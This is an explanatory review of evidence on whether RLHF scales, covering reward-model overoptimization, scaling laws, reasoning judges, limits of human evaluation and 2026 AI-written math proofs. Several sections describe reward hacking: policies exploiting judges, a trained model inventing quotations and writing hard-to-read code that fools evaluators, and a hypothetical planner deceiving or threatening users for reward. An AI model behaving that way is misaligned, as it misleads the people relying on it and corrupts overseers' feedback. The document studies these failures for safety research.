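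But much of the improvement in a reward model doesn't carry over to the policy. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, letting the reward model choose among N answers raised scores far more than training the policy with N answers per prompt did. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, since choosing among N answers takes N times as much compute for every question asked. It still suggests that the reward model could recognize better answers than the policy learned to write. The training algorithm may be partly responsible, although the two that Hou and colleagues compared ended up with nearly the same scores.

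One of their results sounds closer to the pessimists' claim. On AlignBench, a test of general conversation in Chinese, policies trained with the 9B reward model clearly beat those trained with the 32B one. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in people's preferences, and that learning human preferences may not scale. This is a lot to conclude from two reward models and one benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the opposite on ArenaHard, another test of general answers, after training a 7B policy with reward models from 7B to 72B. The largest reward model gave the best results, even after adjusting for style. The 7B reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while their length stayed much more stable with the 72B one.

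The plateau in reasoning scores appeared on tasks with known correct answers, so it isn't evidence that raters had reached their limit.

### Why a larger model can gain less and still finish ahead

Hou and colleagues' most discouraging result is that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With the 32B reward model held fixed, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B one. They call this "inverse scaling", although that phrase usually describes larger models doing worse outright, and here the larger models still improved.

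This can be consistent with the alignment bonus that Anthropic found only in its larger models, because a model's final level is its starting level plus its gain, and a larger model can start higher but gain less. If the reported gains are percentage points, the 200B policy finishes ahead as long as it started more than 2.5 points ahead. A higher start would also leave it less room to improve. For example, if the smaller policy hypothetically rose from 50% to 54.4% and the larger from 80% to 81.9%, RLHF would have corrected 8.8% of the smaller policy's errors and 9.5% of the larger's.

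Gao and colleagues found the same combination comparing a 1.2B policy with a 6B one. They write that larger policies "perform better overall and benefit less" from training against a reward model. The 6B policy didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its gold score and the small reward model's score was almost the same. The researchers had expected a larger policy to peak sooner. They caution that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

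The gains seem more likely to shrink because larger policies have less room to improve than because a 32B reward model isn't good enough to train a 200B policy. Hou and colleagues also tried a 200B reward model, and the gains still shrank as policies grew. However, their experiments don't isolate the effect of having less room to improve.

The laboratories also started from different models. Anthropic measured its gains from plain language models, while Hou and colleagues' policies had already learned to imitate good answers, so RLHF had less to add. Even within Anthropic's results, whether the gain grew with size depended on whether it was measured by test scores or crowdworker ratings. The question of whether larger models gain more from RLHF may have no general answer, because it depends on what the models could already do and what the test measures.

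A model can also be too weak to gain much. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to carry out tasks with software tools. When only success was rewarded, the 1.5B model struggled to start improving, while the 7B model improved quickly and performed better by the end of training. A model that almost never succeeds gets very little reward to learn from. This isn't strictly RLHF, since the reward came from completing the task. But the result makes it plausible that gains rise with size once a model is good enough to earn some reward, then shrink as it runs out of mistakes to correct.

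### Five million more prompts

More training can also make a policy worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a ByteDance paper, reports that adding five million prompts to an initial one million did not improve performance, which peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then slowly declined.

To find out why, the researchers examined the policy's scores on the new prompts. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was a correct solution where one existed and otherwise the best of several answers from the starting model. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, apparently beating the reference. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained verbal patterns that raised the score without improving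 the answer. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

How long training kept raising test scores depended on the source of the reward. On tasks where a program checked the answer, for instance by running code, scores rose throughout. Where the reward model had a correct solution to compare with, they rose until about step 2,800. Where it relied only on preferences, they stopped rising at about step 2,100 and then fell. This suggests that the learned reward became unreliable before the policy reached the limit of what it could learn. But the tasks differed along with the rewards, so the evidence isn't conclusive. A program can't check creative writing, for example, which may also be harder to improve for other reasons.

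The researchers also remark that the whole RLHF process did only about as well as a method that takes little compute, sampling five answers from the starting model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. But they raised overall scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points over their earlier method by training on the prompts where the policy scored lowest and starting with programming and mathematics. So at least part of the plateau came from the choice and order of prompts.

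### What ten times as many comparisons buy

None of these studies gives a formula for how much a developer should expect from more human comparisons. Gao and colleagues had varied the number but found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, then the gain over the starting model grows roughly as

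√min(log M, K).

The logarithm comes from a simplified model with a vast number of possible answers, whose qualities are independent and follow a bell curve. A comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the most a policy can do is pick the best of those. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That rises to 2.5 for the best of 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For large n, the average for the best of n grows like √(2 log n).

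The divergence budget imposes a separate limit. A policy that has to stay close to the starting model can't concentrate on answers that the starting model would rarely write, however good the data. In the simplified picture this caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. Whichever limit is lower decides the result. The full upper bound is

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the answers and p is the fraction of answers in the stock that are relevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of this bound.

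If data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by about 12%, because the natural logarithms are 9.2 and 11.5 and the square root of their ratio is 1.12. The next tenfold increase, to a million, adds about 10%, and the one after that adds 8%. A thousand times as much data therefore increases the gain by about a third. If the divergence budget is the limit, extra comparisons add nothing, while doubling the budget raises the gain by 41%.

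These percentages depend on the simplest version of the law. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, only a hundredth of the comparisons count. The step from 10,000 to 100,000 is then worth about 22% rather than 12%, because there is more left to learn. The curves the researchers fitted to their experiments also include a constant, so the 12% doesn't apply to them directly.

In those experiments they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model they tried best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score it reached. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation, one based on log M for 99.0%, and a straight line in M for only 57%. Returns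 therefore clearly diminish for that model, but the fits barely distinguish √log M from log M. With the two larger models, statistical tests favoured √log M.

The researchers then added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the same slow growth appeared. This offers only limited reassurance about human error, because the noise was random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but a mistake that most raters share would not.

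Aouad and colleagues also did not run RLHF itself. They tested best-of-N and reweighted a fixed pool of answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. They add to the engineers' complaint an estimate of how quickly returns diminish. On their account, more comparisons always help, provided that the divergence budget grows too, but each further improvement takes several times as much data as the last.

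### Judges that reason before they answer

A natural way to improve the reward is to let the reward model think. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the reward model is a language model that reads two short stories and writes down which is better. "Answer-Only" judges give a verdict straight away, while "Thinking" judges reason first. The paper uses both kinds to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, through online direct preference optimization. In this method, the policy writes two stories, the judge chooses one, and training makes the chosen story more likely without computing a separate reward score.

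A 32B gold model labeled the judges' training data and rated the finished policies. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with the voters 79% of the time on stories outside its training data.

Thinking judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than Answer-Only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by Answer-Only judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model. Even among Thinking judges, accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. A judge checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%.

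Larger policies started getting worse sooner when trained against a 4B Thinking judge. The 8B policy peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy near step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended at around step 460. In a related comparison, the 4B policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These ratings are in Elo points, so the gold model would prefer the step-320 policy's story to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

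Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. That would be a problem for scaling RLHF, but each peak comes from a single training run. The 8B policy also reached the highest peak of the four, so it would still have been the best choice for a developer who stopped training at the peak. With Answer-Only judges, larger policies earned higher gold ratings at every size tested. Gao and colleagues found that policy size didn't affect when the peak occurred, but they measured KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, so the earlier finding doesn't resolve the question. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records had been smoothed in ways they couldn't fully reconstruct.

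Larger judges also helped. Each doubling in the size of an Answer-Only judge was associated with about 136 more Elo points for the policy, and the improvement continued when the judge was larger than the policy it trained. On this evidence, a developer who hits a plateau may do better to use a larger judge than to train for longer.

### What a gold model cannot reveal

Three of these studies depend on a gold model that was larger than the reward models under test. Using a gold model makes thousands of evaluations practical, but it also limits which errors the experiments can detect. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, an error shows up only as a difference between the small reward model and the 6B gold model. Any errors in how the 6B model represents people's preferences, and any mistakes people made in judging the answers, count as correct by definition.

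A gold model trained on the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, would probably score responses higher for including web addresses that didn't work, because the crowdworkers preferred those responses. The small reward model would learn the same preference from the gold model, and the policy would then learn to invent more of these addresses. Every score in the experiment would go up and the researchers would record an improvement, and using a larger gold model wouldn't prevent this.

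Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people intend as a second source of overoptimization, and call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of the work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to people. Their small reward models and their gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have made the same errors. If so, the experiments understate how far a policy's score can drift from human judgment.

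Raychev and colleagues had a similar worry, because their gold model was an Answer-Only judge and might share the preferences of the Answer-Only judges it was rating. They had a different, much larger language model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks. It chose the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of them, or about half. A policy could also get high gold ratings for stories with little variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy at its peak opened with the same line.

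Hou and colleagues' tests don't have this weakness, because a persuasive but wrong solution to a mathematics problem won't match the answer key, even if every rater and reward model approves of it. But the reward model in that study was also trained on correctness labels, so the raters' mistakes had little chance to affect how the policy learned to solve mathematics problems.

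## Why human judgement is expected to set a limit

The best-known reason for expecting RLHF to fail eventually would apply even to a developer with unlimited data, flawless algorithms and a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly. The argument has four steps:

1. RLHF rewards the answers that raters approve of.
2. Raters' approval tracks true quality only on work they are able to judge.
3. As models become more capable, more of their work falls outside that range.
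4. On that work, training rewards answers for looking good, whether or not they are good.

RLHF's training objective implies that it rewards approval. It is also hard to deny that approval depends on raters' ability to judge, but that ability can be partial, and its extent matters a lot. The step about more capable models is a prediction, which could prove wrong if people kept asking mostly for things they could check, or if better models also explained their work better. The conclusion is about what training rewards, which does not by itself determine what a model learns. If it is easier for a policy to get an answer right than to make a wrong one convincing, rewarding answers that look good will still tend to improve the policy.

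### From a party planner to superintelligence

In his essay on what a technique should scale to handle, Christiano imagines an AI system that plans parties and learns from a user who presses a button to reward it. If the system is much better at planning parties than the user, it will be "forced to produce a party plan that looks good to the user", which may not be the plan for the best party. Christiano compares this with a system whose income depends on its parties. That system would use all its skill to throw the most profitable party it could. So the user benefits less from the planner's skill than a planner working for itself would, and the difference grows as the planner improves.

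Christiano also worried that the same system might deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button, because it pursues the reward regardless of the user's opinion. Even an excellent judge of parties would face that problem. Still, he guessed at the time that doing nothing about control would work out, because people would learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does anything much.

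OpenAI took up the argument in 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* said that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are. It announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to work out how to control such systems.

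The announcement gives no evidence that supervision will fail, presumably because this seemed obvious for a machine far more intelligent than its supervisors. It also leaves open how far short of superintelligence supervision would start to fail. A footnote adds two other assumptions that could break down: that models continue to behave well in situations unlike their training, and that they can't detect and undermine supervision. Neither concerns how well raters judge. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that a policy can behave badly after training even if every reward it received was correct. The limit on human judgement is therefore one of several reasons RLHF might fail, and removing it would not be enough to make the method safe.

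A year later, Leike (2024) was more tentative. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about work from his time at OpenAI, he said there was "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale". The evidence came from experiments in which small models stood in for human raters, and he described applying the results to people as reasoning by analogy. He also thought the problem had not arrived yet, because people hired to look at answers from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether they were good.

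Leike treats supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors as much the same problem as supervising AI on hard tasks. The argument can therefore matter before any model is more intelligent than people in general. Human judgement can reach its limit at different times for different tasks and different raters. Anthropic's crowdworkers had reached it in 2022 for the history of the word "gaol", which an etymologist could have judged without trouble.

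According to *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, RLHF "works very well" for teaching current systems rules such as not lying, but depends on people understanding what the AI does. The chapter compares people supervising superhuman AI to first graders supervising people with several doctorates.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

The following example is invented, and simpler than real RLHF, but it shows how approval and accuracy can come apart. Suppose raters either accept or reject each answer. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters accept, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that they accept as right. Then

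approval = p·a + (1 − p)·f.

If a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). Training could raise that rate by making the model more accurate or more persuasive.

| Invented model | p | a | f | Approval | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
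| More accurate | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68% | 82% |
| More persuasive | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 72.5% | 59% |

The persuasive model gets the highest approval but is right no more often than the original. People who relied on the answers they approved would be worse off, since 41% of those answers would be wrong, up from 33%. Even the size of the rise in approval doesn't show whether a model has become more accurate. If f alone rose from 0.4 to 0.56, approval would reach 68%, the same as for the more accurate model.

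The formula also shows the incentives. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds a − f points of approval, which is 0.4 for the original model. Raising the false positive rate by one point adds 1 − p, or 0.5. As f gets closer to a, improving accuracy adds less approval, and when the two are equal it adds none, which is one precise way to define work that raters can't judge. If f is higher than a, as it might be where a common misconception sounds more plausible than the truth, training favours wrong answers.

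The same arithmetic is partly reassuring, because a more capable model has less to gain from persuasion on a fixed set of questions. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only 0.05 points from each extra point of f, since only 5% of its answers are wrong. The incentive returns when people use the better model for harder questions, where p is low again and f is probably higher.

Casper and colleagues describe how a model could come to mislead raters without intending to deceive them. If a pretrained model tends to sound confident when it is correct, raters who reward correct answers will also reward confident ones. The reward model learns to score confidence highly, and training then makes the policy sound confident more often, including when it is wrong.

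The usual tests may not reveal the problem either. Developers often test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues point out that this test relies on human approval, just as the training did, so the two are likely to fail together.

### Mistakes that more raters can fix

Casper and colleagues list ten problems with human feedback and call six of them tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. The tractable ones include unrepresentative or malicious raters and mistakes caused by haste or boredom. Raters paid by the example have a reason to hurry, and some crowdworkers have passed their work on to chatbots.

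The paper also treats missing information as a tractable problem. In one experiment it cites, people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, where it looked as if it were reaching for the object. This is the party planner's problem in a very simple system, and the people judging the images knew what grasping was. A second camera angle would presumably have solved the problem.

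Two of the four problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental make up the evaluation limit. People can't judge difficult work well, and they can be misled. The other two concern the cost of good feedback and how much information each kind of feedback carries. More time and information don't necessarily help. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, although they had unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. People ordinarily do both tasks, which suggests that there is no sharp boundary between work that raters can judge and work that they can't.

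"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" acknowledges that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. Evaluators' carelessness counts as tractable because developers can clearly reduce it, even though they will never eliminate it. Developers can also reduce many of the fundamental problems, but they have to compensate for whatever remains with other safety measures.

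Optimists can reply that raters' mistakes don't matter much, because they average out. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

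RLHF does something similar even if only one person sees each pair of answers, because the reward model learns from many people's choices between similar answers. If raters choose the better kind of answer 80% of the time, a reward model fitted to those choices will score that kind about 1.39 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2). It will then rank such pairs correctly every time, so it can be more reliable than any of the people whose choices trained it.

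The reply holds only if raters are right more often than wrong about the kind of answer in question and their mistakes are independent. If each of three raters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right just 35% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one of them.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which everybody compares carefully and the result is still wrong. The evaluator always values action A at 1. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this in only 40% of cases and takes B to be worth nothing in the other 60%. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model from the first part of this discussion would learn to score A about 0.41 points higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. With the penalty constant β at 0.1 and both actions equally likely at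 the start, the ideal policy would choose A about 58 times as often as B. More comparisons would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not correct the error.

Another reason to doubt that raters' errors will stay independent under RLHF is that training selects for the errors they share. A wrong answer that fools four raters in five earns much more reward than one that fools only one in five, so the policy learns to write more answers that most raters wrongly accept. Even if most mistakes are random at first, those that remain after optimization will tend to be the ones raters have in common.

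### Judging is often easier than producing

Leike's hopes depend on some work being easier to check than to do. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers, neither of them 1, that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute. He thinks alignment research is also easier to check than to do, and he would rather have people evaluate an AI system's work than write examples for it to copy.

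If he is right, RLHF can take a model beyond what its raters could do themselves. That is an advantage over imitation, which left Christiano's self-driving car with a human driver's reaction time. It also explains how crowdworkers who aren't professional writers can improve a model's writing. They may be able to tell which of two texts is better even if they couldn't have written either, just as the party guest may be able to compare two parties without being able to organize one.

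But the reply defeats the argument only if a person's ability to judge keeps up with the model's ability to produce, and judging can be easier than producing without keeping up. Suppose someone can write essays up to a certain standard and reliably recognize essays somewhat above it. Their feedback can improve a model until it reaches the higher standard, but beyond that they can't reliably recognize better essays. On this picture, the gap between judging and producing raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

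Leike would raise the limit further by giving the evaluator an AI assistant, for instance one that points out flaws. If the assistant's job is easier than the original task, people may be able to check its work, and another assistant could help them do so. This is the basic idea of scalable oversight. Whether it still counts as RLHF depends partly on the definition, since a person still supplies the preference, with an assistant's help.

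Correctly rejecting a proof or a program is also easier than correctly accepting it. A rater needs only one error to reject the work, and confirming that error may take seconds once somebody has pointed it out. To accept the work, the rater has to be satisfied that there are no errors anywhere, and the false positive rate depends on how well raters do this. A program can pass every test its user thinks of and still have a security hole, because a user who doesn't know that such holes exist won't look for one.

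A user who asks for a party plan can easily check it against a budget, a guest list and a taste in music. An experienced planner would also ask whether the neighbours will complain or the caterer tends to cancel. Knowing what to check is a large part of the skill the user lacks. If the user never thinks of these questions, a plan that ignores them looks just as good as one that deals with them.

The user could hold the party first and reward the planner afterwards, since results are usually easier to judge than plans. This works well where results come quickly and failure does little harm. It is less useful for advice whose effects take decades to appear, or for anything dangerous. One of Leike's examples is whether an AI agent would harm a human during a long series of actions, which he wants to find out without letting the agent carry them out.

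### Learning from the cases people can judge

Developers may not need good judgements on every task, because a model that learned what people want from easy cases could apply it to hard ones. Leike calls the extreme version "RLHF YOLO" (you only live once), in which developers collect ordinary human feedback and hope that the model has understood human values deeply enough. He said he had been sceptical of it, but thought researchers should run the experiment.

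Models can generalize beyond the feedback they receive. Anthropic's conversational RLHF improved large models' programming with almost no feedback about code. In OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, although Leike reports much weaker results when the task was to predict human preferences.

For this reply to work, the model has to learn the right rule. If raters are always correct about easy cases, their choices fit "give good answers" and "give answers that these raters will approve of" equally well. The two rules differ only on hard cases, where there is no feedback, so the data can't favour either. Which one the model learns will depend on what it already knows from pretraining and on which rule is easier for it to represent. Optimists can reasonably say that a model trained on a vast amount of human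 writing already has a good idea of what people mean by a correct answer or a kind act, but whether RLHF makes it act on that idea is an empirical question.

Feedback on hard cases can make matters worse. If raters make consistent mistakes on these cases, their choices fit the second rule better than the first, and a model has to learn the mistakes to predict those choices well. A developer who relied on generalization would therefore want to leave out comparisons that the raters weren't competent to make. Ordinary RLHF collects feedback on whatever prompts its customers or crowdworkers supply, so the reply defends a more selective version than the one in common use. That version requires developers to know which judgements to trust.

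### Seven hundred manuscripts and too few referees

A recent example of expert judges falling behind comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that they covered 372 families of results and included solutions to hundreds of open questions. This is evidence about how hard judging is, not about RLHF, which may have played no part in producing the proofs.

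OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised another fourteen. OpenAI had said from the start that some of the results might contain errors.

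OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have such a version, so the rest need human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found one with a formal proof.

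Some specialists couldn't get far enough to look for errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an article by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The writer also consulted ChatGPT, which dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. Without an expert audit, no one can tell whether the AI that wrote the proof or the AI that rejected it was wrong.

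In the approval formula, these readers may have a low a as well as an uncertain f, since they could reject a correct proof because it is badly written. A model trained on their approval would probably learn to write more clearly, which could make its errors easier to find. It could also learn to write in the style of a trustworthy paper, which might make its errors harder to find. Approval would go up in both cases.

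The release also shows that whether judging is easier than producing depends on who does each. For a mathematician, reading a proof is still far easier than discovering it. But *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and an expert can easily spend longer than that reading one difficult paper. The model produced work faster than people could judge it, even though they could in principle judge most of it.

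OpenAI had run into the problem on a smaller scale in February, when it tried ten research-level questions from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". After experts commented, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right. But Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that reviewers had rejected one attempt that OpenAI had previously been confident about.

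A shortage of human judges could limit RLHF without limiting AI's abilities. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI would soon solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition conditions, because training would require grading long proofs and "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". The next month OpenAI announced that an experimental model had done it, scoring 35 out of 42. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* concluded that the company had apparently found a more general method that didn't need expert feedback at every step. If other methods keep improving models, the amount of work that people can't judge will grow faster.

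Even formal proof leaves something for people to check. OpenAI published a Lean version of its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Software can confirm that each step follows from the last, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people wanted proved. That is much less work than checking the whole argument, but mathematics is unusual in allowing it. No equivalent software exists for checking party plans, or most of the advice people ask chatbots for.

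## Experiments on outputs that raters judge badly

If the argument is right, training a model on the approval of people who can't judge its work should raise approval while true quality stays flat or falls. An experiment could check this prediction, but only if someone other than the raters can judge the answers.

Researchers work around this by using tasks with known answers and weakening the judge. They give people too little time, hire people with too little skill, or use a small language model in place of a person. These handicaps simulate the limit on human judgement, some more closely than others.

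### Three minutes with a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest to testing the argument directly. They trained models by reinforcement learning and had people judge answers from before and after the training. One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

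The other task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a program for each problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it on their own tests. The researchers used answer keys to measure true quality. Several people had settled the QuALITY answers without a time limit, and an APPS program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, 34 on average.

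The study used two reward models for QuALITY. One learned from earlier human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from about 39,000 preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that their evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. But because it replaced a reward model trained on human judgements, the programming experiment only simulates RLHF in the narrow sense.

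| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The paper's abstract reports that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% and 18.3%. These figures are percentage-point differences, and they come from the first and last rows. In the approval formula, f rose a lot while p barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

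The evaluators kept trying. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few easily misled people can't explain the result.

Training changed the model's errors. On a question about academic publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The original model also invented evidence, but evaluators sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical. One program from the trained coding model passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also tended to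 be harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their own tests.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the answer keys. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

The experiment used only one 7B model for each task, so it can't show whether larger models mislead people more. It also didn't vary the evaluators' ability, which the researchers list as a limitation.

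These tasks were beyond the evaluators because of the time limits. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the evaluators had three. Wen and colleagues took both limits from earlier studies, but a developer could allow more time, and people with enough time had already answered the QuALITY questions correctly. The limits are a fair model of work that takes longer to check than anyone will pay evaluators to spend, such as a proof that needs a week but gets an hour. They are a weaker model of work that people would misjudge however long they had.

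### The story that the reward model never saw

The main published criticism, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), concerns the training, not the time limits. Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, and examined its code after noticing something odd. When they repeated the QuALITY training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

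They found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the story the question was about. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy received only the opening of the story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, between 86% and 88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so the policy could usually do little except guess and then defend its guess.

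The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts also made some difference.

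The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their figures can't rule out that the better model's remaining mistakes may have been more convincing than those it made before training. They also didn't test the task-specific reward model, even though it lacked the story in the same way.

The programming result, which used no reward model trained on human preferences, is the more dependable of the two. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. But *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, says its authors would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

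That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they left the story out on purpose. They argue that people in a hurry can't check a long article either, and that many companies without the largest labs' computing power also have to cut texts short. One commenter objected that the paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice and never mentioned these choices.

Deliberate or not, the omission created an extreme case of a judge who can't evaluate the work. Training against that judge produced arguments that also fooled people who had the story. This supports the last step of the pessimists' argument, that approval rewards looking good when the judge can't tell good work from bad. The experiment doesn't measure how often real raters are in that position. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and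 dispute only how far this experiment shows that incentive affecting standard RLHF.

Neither version tested the case that matters most for very capable models, in which the policy has the information needed to answer and the judge doesn't. Both usually lacked it in the original experiment, and both had it in the repeat. A policy with the full story, trained against a reward model without it, might argue for the correct answer because that is easier, or might learn to argue well for either side.

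### A small model in place of the rater

Researchers can also make the judge less capable by replacing it with a weaker model. In weak-to-strong generalization, they train a small model on a task and use it to label new examples. They then train a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The researchers have the correct labels, so they can still measure the result.

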